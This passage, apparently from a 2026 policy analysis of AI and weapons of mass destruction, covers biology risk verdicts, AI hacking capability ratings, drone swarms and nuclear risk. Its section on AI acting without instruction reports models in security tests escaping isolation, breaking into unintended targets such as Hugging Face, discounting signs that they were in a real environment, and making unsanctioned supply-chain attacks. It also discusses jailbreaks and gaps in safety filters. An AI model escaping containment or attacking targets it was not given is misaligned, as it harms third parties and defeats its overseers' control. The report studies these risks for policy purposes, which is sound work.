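The best reason to believe the verdict is that different experts, working on different tasks from February to November, found the same weaknesses. Anthropic's models recombined published ideas well, but they rarely produced new ones and misjudged which technical problems mattered. A real weapons team would run into these weaknesses too. They would be particularly damaging for a novel weapon, because the team would have no published recipe to check the model's mistakes against.

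Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably falls short of CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision rested heavily on the opinions of a few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks.

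Some of the tests may understate what the model can do. In the RNA test, human participants had two to three hours, and the model was allowed about $50 worth of text at public prices. A specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars, so the reviewers suspected a larger allowance would have raised the model's score. Anthropic suspects the version it used for expert questioning, which had its safeguards removed, showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final model does. All the planning exercises were also short. A world-leading specialist can give months of advice as problems arise, and 16 hours of planning can't show whether a model could do the same.

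Other limits of the evidence may make the risk look greater than it is. Anthropic did not build any of the biological designs, so some that impressed the graders might fail at once in a laboratory. In June, the experts who had developed catastrophic scenarios with the model rated them largely feasible, but they were judging their own work. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial, so experts probably tend to overestimate feasibility when they judge it on paper.

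The verdict is probably right about current models, but the method may not give much warning when that changes. Mowshowitz, who also agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2, complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would count as crossing the threshold, so each model can be moderately better than the last and still fall below it. A related worry raised at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting was that some of the research that shaped policy in 2025 had tested models from 2022.

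The threshold also leaves out an important group, state programmes that already employ world-leading specialists. They don't need a model to replace those specialists, but could benefit from one that helps them work faster. Anthropic's broader statement in June is more informative about these programmes than the verdict is. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

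One part of the uncertainty would be fairly easy to reduce. Phages are harmless to people, and King and colleagues have already shown that a laboratory can build hundreds of AI-designed phages and count how many work. Anthropic could give expert teams several months to complete a phage design task, with and without its latest model, and have a laboratory build the results. If Anthropic decided in advance what success rate would count as replacing a specialist, its conclusion would no longer depend on how convincing graders found a plan.

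## Cyberattack, drone swarms, nuclear weapons and AI acting without instruction

Unlike an AI-designed pathogen, cyberattacks, drone swarms and AI systems that act on their own count as weapons of mass destruction only if they can be as destructive as the weapons on the 1948 list. Nuclear weapons are known to be that destructive, but AI may not change who can get them.

These claims come out very differently on novelty, severity and realism:

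| Claim | What AI makes new | Severity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run cyberattack | Actor, scale and speed | Billions of dollars; mass deaths only if essential services fail for a long time | High for costly attacks, much lower for mass deaths |
| Armed autonomous drone swarm | The weapon | Closer to a chemical attack than a nuclear one | Moderate for states, low for others |
| AI help with building a nuclear weapon | Very little | A destroyed city | Low |
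| AI in decisions about nuclear war | Part of the cause | Nuclear war | Plausible, but nobody has a good estimate |
| AI acting without instruction | The cause | No known upper limit | The first steps have happened; the later ones are speculative |

### What Astra's Critical rating measures

A zero-day is a security flaw that a program's makers don't know about, so they have no repair ready when someone first uses it. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into a working attack. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity, its label for threats without a ready precedent, if the model meets either of two conditions:

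- With suitable tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity, and develop working exploits for them, in many real critical systems that are already well protected, or "hardened".
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new way to attack hardened targets and carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI tied this threshold to the fear that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

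On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. On September 1, it concluded that Astra did. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on that version, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In the expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its hardened browser opened a single file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an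 ordinary user's account.

Outside testers found a similar improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security firm ran with OpenAI on current software and devices. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The difficulty labels are rough, since Sol did slightly better on the challenges labelled hard than on the easy ones. Astra was hardly better at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with Sol's 51%. That matters for the worst scenarios, because an intruder in a power company's network has to go unnoticed until the attack is ready.

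The rating is therefore good evidence of a new ability to break software, but it doesn't measure how many people an attack would harm. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but breaking into them is not the same as attacking a power station.

The rating also describes what the model can do with full access, which most users don't have. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, but OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. It at first reserved the most advanced uses for a small group of testers.

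### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

Five months earlier, Anthropic had decided not to release a model to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, would go to a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, lists some of what the model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It had also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to combine them into complete attacks.

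Sceptics doubted that this was much of an advance. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing security product, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that the small models had received very detailed context, such as which part of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. That is a much easier task than searching a whole program. A defender could still have a cheap model check every part of a program in turn, but would then need a way to sort the real flaws from many false alarms.

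Other objections concerned individual results. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cites a researcher's point that the Firefox attacks worked only with some common security features turned off. In curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

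Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighed the public evidence and found that each side was right about a different skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at developing exploits, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded serious flaws at 262% above the 2025 level, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking for them.

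The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to capture. An early version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten, the source of the 60% in Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimate. In three of ten attempts, the later version also completed a second simulation, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes as an attack on an industrial control system.

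These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access to them, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended system. The publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI notes that people used its uneventful launch as an argument against the alarm. The argument is fair against predictions of immediate disaster, but it rests on only a few months of evidence.

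If the lead was about seven months, withholding one model could give defenders roughly that much time. The independent developer Willison thought the delay worthwhile (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). That judgement holds even if Mythos Preview was only somewhat better than its rivals, because software makers needed the time anyway.

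### Whether a cyberattack can kill on a large scale

The record of past cyberattacks is reassuring about the risk of deaths. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world and caused damage that a White House assessment put at about $10 billion, but there are no confirmed deaths. The shipping company Maersk, one of the victims, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

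A month earlier, an attack called WannaCry had disrupted hospitals across England. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, counts it among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) studied hospital records and found no increase in mortality, although they called mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. A London hospital trust did conclude that delays after a 2024 cyberattack on a blood-testing company had contributed to one patient's death. These harms are still far smaller than those a nerve agent can cause.

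Two features of cyberattacks limit the harm they do. Malicious code harms people only through something that depends on a computer, so staff have a chance to notice and switch to manual methods. Computers can also be repaired in ways that people cannot. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand.

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and they can search their own code before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", an advantage that may be temporary. CyberScoop reports a less hopeful view, that attackers can adopt new tools at once while companies and governments must wait for committee and legal approval. WannaCry supports this view, since it used a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier.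 Some routers will never be patched because their manufacturers have gone out of business. Defensive tools may also disappoint in practice. *When AI leaves the lab*, about the British government's own trials, warns that high benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real use.

The case that cyberattacks could cause mass deaths depends on many attacks happening at once. Suppose a region has ten crews that can restore damaged control systems, and each repair takes two days. If 200 sites failed together, the last would not be restored for 40 days. Meanwhile, water pumps would stop and hospitals would run out of fuel for their generators. When a winter storm caused days of power cuts in Texas in 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold. A failure that lasted weeks and covered several states could plausibly kill thousands.

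AI matters here because attacking 200 sites, each with different equipment, used to require many specialised teams. A company or criminal can run as many copies of an AI agent as it can buy computing power for. Repairs would take much longer if the attack broke machinery, as the Stuxnet program broke Iranian centrifuges. A large electrical transformer, for example, can take more than a year to replace.

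The scenario is coherent, but several of its steps are untested. The agents would have to get into many monitored networks, understand unfamiliar machinery, and avoid setting off an early alarm that would warn the other sites. Criminals have little reason to try, because they would earn less from a blackout that kills thousands than from a ransom. A state would have to expect retaliation.

An AI-run cyberattack that causes billions in losses is therefore realistic, and it would count as new in its actors, scale and speed. Such an attack could kill about as many people as a serious chemical attack. Nothing so far suggests that a cyberattack could kill as many as a nuclear bomb or a pandemic.

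### What AI added to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The attacker, the motive, the kind of target and the trick of deceiving employees were all familiar. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean group for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new, and that it belonged to Binance. So the evidence points to a new weakness in the victim's defences rather than to hackers made more skilful by AI. An experiment measuring how much a chatbot improved hackers' performance would not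 have detected that weakness.

The theft was four times as large as the one at Bybit, but the amount stolen depends partly on how much money an exchange holds, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI added to the loss. To work that out, investigators would have to establish whether the thieves could have reached the money without hijacking the tool.

The case also shows the weakness of defining a catastrophe by cost. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts financial losses as well as damage, so the $6.3 billion loss is more than six times its threshold for a single incident. But emptying an exchange is not comparable to using a weapon of mass destruction.

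### Drone swarms

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of unconventional weapons, argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. In such a swarm, the drones share information, coordinate their movements and choose targets without a person approving each attack. He reasons that a large enough swarm could cause as much harm as traditional weapons of mass destruction, and that it can't reliably spare civilians because nobody can supervise thousands of separate decisions to kill.

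AI is essential to a large drone swarm. In June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. According to Ukraine, each drone had its own operator. The operation shows that an attacker can secretly launch drones from deep inside enemy territory, but human control limits how many it can use. At one operator per drone, an attack with 10,000 drones would need 10,000 operators unless software replaced them.

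One objection is that a drone swarm would have to be very large to cause mass casualties. Suppose each drone carries a charge the size of a grenade, a quarter of them get through, and each of those kills one person. Killing 1,000 people would take 4,000 drones, and killing 50,000, which is on the scale of Hiroshima, would take 200,000. The attacker would have to buy, arm, charge, transport and launch them all. Russia and Ukraine each make drones in the millions, so a state could manufacture enough. But a state with that much industry already has artillery and bombers, so a swarm may add little to the number of people the state could kill. A terrorist group would gain more, but would find it much harder to assemble thousands of armed drones unnoticed.

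The argument about control has a different weakness, which is that lack of control is a reason to ban a weapon but doesn't determine how much it destroys. Like the drones, a landmine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and governments still treat it as a conventional weapon. This part of Kallenborn's case should also weaken as AI improves and the drones make fewer mistakes.

But better recognition could also make swarms more frightening, because a swarm that reliably identified its targets could kill the members of one ethnic group or political party across a city and leave the buildings standing. Artillery can't do that, so the comparison with existing weapons understates what would be new.

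Swarms could also deliver the weapons on the 1948 list. Aum Shinrikyo had sarin but failed to spread it effectively, and drones might have solved that problem. The weapon would still clearly be a chemical one, but AI would have made it easier to spread.

Kallenborn is right that a drone swarm would be a new kind of weapon, and a state could probably build one. On present evidence, its destructive effect would be similar to that of a chemical attack, which is enough to meet the UN's 1948 definition of a weapon of mass destruction. So far, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under a treaty on conventional weapons.

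### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon stopped being the main obstacle to building one long before AI. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design, but building the bomb would have required plutonium, which they didn't have and a chatbot couldn't have supplied.

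Better technical advice adds little to a group's chance of building a nuclear bomb because obtaining enough fissile material is so hard. Suppose a group has a one in a million chance of obtaining the material and, if it does, an even chance of building a working bomb. Its overall chance is one in two million. Even perfect advice on building the bomb would raise this to only one in a million.

AI could matter more if it helped someone produce or steal the material itself. A government that already had reactors or enrichment plants might use it to solve engineering problems or hide the work from inspectors, and thieves might use it to defeat a storage site's security. OpenAI's definition of the risk covers these cases, since it includes the possibility that a model could enable, or significantly speed up, the development of or access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

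OpenAI keeps nuclear risk in a research category, below the risks it tracks most closely, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. If the danger grew, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. The placement therefore reflects the difficulty of testing at least as much as a judgement that the risk is small. The scarcity of nuclear material is a better reason to think the risk is small.

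That reason doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which OpenAI puts in the same category. AI advice could plausibly help someone use a radioactive source stolen from a hospital, though with far smaller effects than a nuclear bomb. In a 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, scavengers opened a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000 for contamination, though a deliberate attack might do more harm.

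AI in military decision-making poses a different risk, which is that people might use existing weapons by mistake. This danger isn't entirely new. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. But an AI system that summarises intelligence or recommends a response could produce a convincing explanation for a false alarm, and commanders who rely on fast analysis may leave themselves less time to question it.

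AI could also make a first strike more tempting even when it works correctly. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) discusses the possibility that AI will help countries find an enemy's hidden missile launchers. A government that feared losing its missiles might decide to fire them early.

There is little direct evidence. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models play the leaders of nations in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, and the simulation gave them the final decision. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't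 cover the quality of the advice those humans receive.

Even a tiny effect on the chance of nuclear war would matter. To use invented figures, if AI raised the yearly chance by one in a thousand and such a war killed 50 million people, expected deaths would rise by 50,000 a year. Nobody knows whether AI will raise the chance or lower it by catching human errors. Chatbot filters would not affect this risk, because nobody in this scenario asks for help with a weapon.

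### AI acting without instruction

The main protection against biological attack so far may be that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. There is no such protection if an AI system can cause harm that no person intended, which makes AI acting without instruction the clearest case of a new cause. The number of attempts in the formula for expected harm then depends on how many tasks AI agents perform and how often one goes badly wrong, rather than on how many people want to kill. If agents carried out ten billion tasks a year, and one in a billion led to a serious attack on someone's computers, there would be ten such attacks a year that no person intended. Unlike most industrial accidents, these attacks could come from systems that were working well.

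OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. At the highest of three levels, a model outperforms the best human experts in most complex projects, evades monitoring, and can acquire resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, so they are less settled than its thresholds for biology or hacking.

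The early part of this scenario happened in 2026. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence of similar breaches by its own models. AISI also detected unsanctioned behaviour in one of its routine tests and described it as "possible, sustained, and new".

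These incidents show that a model can attack a real organisation that nobody chose as a target, and that skilled developers can fail to contain the model. They happened at more than one company, so they can't all be the fault of a single careless team.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. People had asked the models to attack something as part of hacking tests, and the models chose the wrong target or went too far. In the cases Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Nobody died, and to cause mass casualties a model would also have to reach systems on which many lives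 depend, do damage that people could not quickly repair, and keep going after people tried to shut it down.

A model could cause a catastrophe without having that as a goal. The attackers behind NotPetya targeted Ukraine with a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that many others then install. Their program went on to damage companies around the world, including some in Russia. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If a model did this on the real internet, the damage could spread well beyond anything its task required.

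AISI's finding is awkward for OpenAI, which had described Astra as its most aligned model to date. OpenAI had set up decoy targets, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned problem. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. AISI's and OpenAI's results are compatible, because their tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. They suggest that good behaviour in one situation is limited evidence of good behaviour in another, especially when the developer has just learned to test for the first.

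OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the danger was greatest inside the company, where researchers had weakened those safeguards to find out what the models could do. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered this testing.

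## Deciding how urgent a risk is when the evidence is incomplete

The dangers described so far differ greatly in likelihood, but likelihood alone doesn't determine which to deal with first. A risk is urgent if waiting makes it much harder to deal with. Urgency depends on how fast the dangerous ability is growing, how long the remedies take to build, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

Suppose one risk has a steady 1% chance of occurring each year, and a government could remove it in a month. Another has only a 0.1% chance this year, but that chance doubles every year and the remedy takes five years. If the government starts on the second risk now, the remedy will arrive when the yearly chance is 3.2%. If it waits until the chance reaches 1%, a little over three years from now, the remedy will arrive when the chance is about 32%. The first risk is ten times as likely today, but postponing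 work on it by a month adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that it occurs.

### Open-weight models and slow defences

A company's filters protect the public from a dangerous AI ability only until models outside the company's control have it too. Other defences therefore need to be in place by roughly the time open-weight models catch up.

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models only about three to seven months behind closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score on a general index of ability that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, put the gap at six to seven months.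 *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that result in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap may have narrowed since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag would disappear if those rates continued.

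In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1, and Ergo matched the closed model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had put both Claude models behind biology filters, but anyone can now download models with similar overall scores. The downloadable models may be worse at biology, because a general index might hide a weakness there, especially if a developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Still, it would be unwise to plan on filters delaying access to dangerous biology capabilities by much more than half a year.

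Safeguards also differ greatly between developers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 open and closed models from ten major developers. On questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public, the gap between the most and least cautious models was more than 90 percentage points, and an attacker can choose the least cautious one.

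Some defences can keep up with this pace. When researchers showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders, developers updated it within months. Getting every DNA company to use such software takes far longer. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it made screening a condition for researchers who buy DNA with federal money, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. In February 2026, senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) called the most significant policy development of the period. After a bill like this passes, an agency usually has to write rules and companies need time to comply.

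A dangerous ability could spread from a closed model to a downloadable one in three to seven months, while a legal requirement for screening has taken more than 15 years and is still incomplete. A government that waits for the ability to appear before it starts work on the law will almost certainly be too late. This is a strong reason to start early on biological risk, even if the yearly chance of an epidemic is as low as most forecasters think.

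### The eleven months without filters

Anthropic's main safeguards against biological misuse are filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic also runs more powerful checks afterwards to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. It worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which would get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field.

In the worst known failure of these safeguards, which involved no jailbreak, the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. The Next Web reported that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have stopped even someone with basic scientific training who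 wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read all the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

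This is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic itself says an attacker would most likely have come in through a red-teaming job, where asking for help with a weapon looks like part of the work. Thirty harmless conversations out of 378 are compatible with nearly a tenth of the group being malicious. Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were too short to have helped much. Mowshowitz doubts this, because an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer.

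In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August it changed that rating retroactively to "low". It had found no victim and no attack. The February assessment had simply left out the contractor platforms, and Anthropic now thought it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". (In the same report it also raised its rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, because of the cybersecurity incidents.)

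An undiscovered gap in the filters can add more risk than their known error rate. Suppose filters stop 99% of dangerous requests when they work, and there is a 5% chance that some unknown fault makes them useless. On average, about 6% of dangerous requests then get through, most of them because of the possible fault. Improving the filters from 99% to 99.9% would only lower that average to about 5%. Anthropic could reduce the risk more by looking for other settings that turn the filters off.

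A second incident at the same vendors supports this. A few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without blocking filters for about two weeks of their access. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the discovery came from an outside tip.

### The precautionary argument

People who want strong measures before anyone has proved the danger usually rely on an argument like this:

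1. The harm would be irreversible.
2. Society can't learn to manage the danger by trial and error, because the first error could be the catastrophe.
3. Proof will come too late to act on.
4. Precaution is affordable.

If all four premises are true, it seems reasonable to act without waiting for proof. Each of them is open to challenge, though.

Every death is irreversible, including deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure, so irreversibility alone doesn't set an epidemic apart. An epidemic is different because it can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. But governments can still slow it, treat the sick and develop vaccines, so the harm is irreversible for the people who die early on and less clearly so for society as a whole. Publishing a model's weights is the strongest example of an irreversible step, because the developer can't recall them.

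People can learn a lot from harmless trials, which the claim about trial and error leaves out. Researchers have asked novices to make safe viruses, built AI-designed phages and set up decoy targets for AI agents. Anthropic learned from the filter gap, and as far as anyone knows, nobody was hurt. But harmless trials cover only some of the steps in an attack. Nobody can test whether an engineered virus would spread through a city, or whether hospitals would cope, without risking a disaster.

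In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey give reasons to fear that proof of the risk will come late. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they assume attackers will lack tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone, but not how many others tried and failed. An explosive is also much easier to test than a virus.

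One objection to the premise that proof comes late is that partial evidence has come early. By spring 2025, a model had outscored virologists on a written test, and no AI-enabled epidemic had occurred. Policymakers don't need proof if they can act on such warnings. But these warnings may be getting weaker. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no sign that Anthropic had introduced a new automated test for novel weapons since May 28. Its reviewers expect tests that depend on expert graders to become impractical as models improve faster.

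Whether precaution is worth its drawbacks depends on the size of the risk, which is disputed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt a novel weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. The report's total estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers the estimates too low, partly because Anthropic thinks some states already have weapons programmes.

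Anthropic also estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If we take that figure to be $200 billion, the expected damage from novel weapons is about $40 billion a year at the top of Anthropic's range and $100 million at the bottom. A precaution that removed the whole risk for $1 billion a year would prevent about 40 times its cost in expected damage at the top of the range, but only a tenth of its cost at the bottom.

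A more general problem is that any imagined catastrophe could pass the test. Suppose someone warns that a chatbot will one day hypnotise its users into mass suicide. The harm would be irreversible, nobody could learn from the first mistake, proof would come too late, and a filter on the word "hypnosis" would take almost no effort to add. The four premises describe how bad the harm would be and how easy it is to prevent, but none of them requires evidence that it could happen.

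The argument can support opposite policies. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including regulation, because each carries some risk of disaster. Blocking AI models from answering biology questions might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic. That harm would also be irreversible, and proof of it would come too late.

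The argument therefore also needs OpenAI's plausibility condition as a premise, and evidence for at least some of the steps that lead to the harm. The hypnotic chatbot fails this condition, but engineered epidemics meet it, because viruses cause pandemics, skilled people can build viruses, and AI already helps with some of the work. Even then, the argument justifies only precautions whose burden is proportionate to the risk, preferably ones that people can reverse if the fear proves mistaken.

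### "We cannot rule it out" as a standard

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, although the result of its planning trial fell just short of the company's threshold. The company said it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, though it had not established that it was. In a press report that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Jared Kaplan, then Anthropic's chief scientist, said someone might try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

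OpenAI used the same standard in August 2026 when it slowed the release of Astra, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI's suspicion about Astra's hacking ability proved correct, and waiting for proof would have delayed the company's preparations.

The main argument for the "cannot rule out" standard is that the available tests are weak. A developer that waited for proof of danger could release a dangerous model just because its trial was too small. Under this standard, uncertainty leads to more protection, and the developer has a reason to run better tests.

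No experiment can rule out a danger completely, if "rule out" is taken literally. Suppose a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the company's test clears 90% of safe models and mistakenly clears 30% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, there is still about an 8% chance that it is dangerous. Saying that the company "cannot rule out" danger doesn't settle whether 8% is too much.

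How likely a danger must be to justify acting depends on the action a company is considering. If a filter would cost $5 million and prevent $100 million of harm from a dangerous model, it is worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If withholding the model would prevent the same harm but cost $30 million, the chance would have to be above 30%. An 8% chance would therefore justify the filter but not withholding the model. People ignore this difference when they treat "we cannot rule it out" as a sufficient reason for any restriction, or when they dismiss the phrase as meaningless.

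The standard also becomes less useful as models become too capable for existing tests to measure. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If that happens in biology, a company will be unable to rule out danger from any new model, and the standard will no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest.

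Anthropic seems to apply a less cautious standard to novel weapons. For known weapons, it was enough that the company could not rule out serious help. In 2026 it still judged the threshold for novel weapons "not crossed" despite its growing doubts, although it restricted Fable 5's help with biology anyway. Mowshowitz now expects companies in general to behave this way, rewording or ignoring a threshold if crossing it looks harmless, and taking precautions if a model looks dangerous but technically falls short. He considers most of the recent decisions sensible, but points out that thresholds were originally meant to commit companies in advance.

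### What it cost to block biology questions

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters that, as a precaution, blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, but that would also have denied the model to programmers, lawyers and everyone else with no interest in biology.

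In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut blocked biology questions by 85%. People could again ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

The main difficulty is that dangerous and beneficial work can look identical. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that research.

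Harmless questions also vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that wrongly blocks 20% of harmless questions blocks about 200,000 of them for every malicious question sent. If the revision removes 85% of those mistakes, the figure falls to 30,000. At a dollar of inconvenience per mistake, the broad filter would be worth having if each malicious question it stopped would have caused more than $200,000 of expected harm. The threshold for the narrower filter would be $30,000, assuming it catches as many malicious questions.

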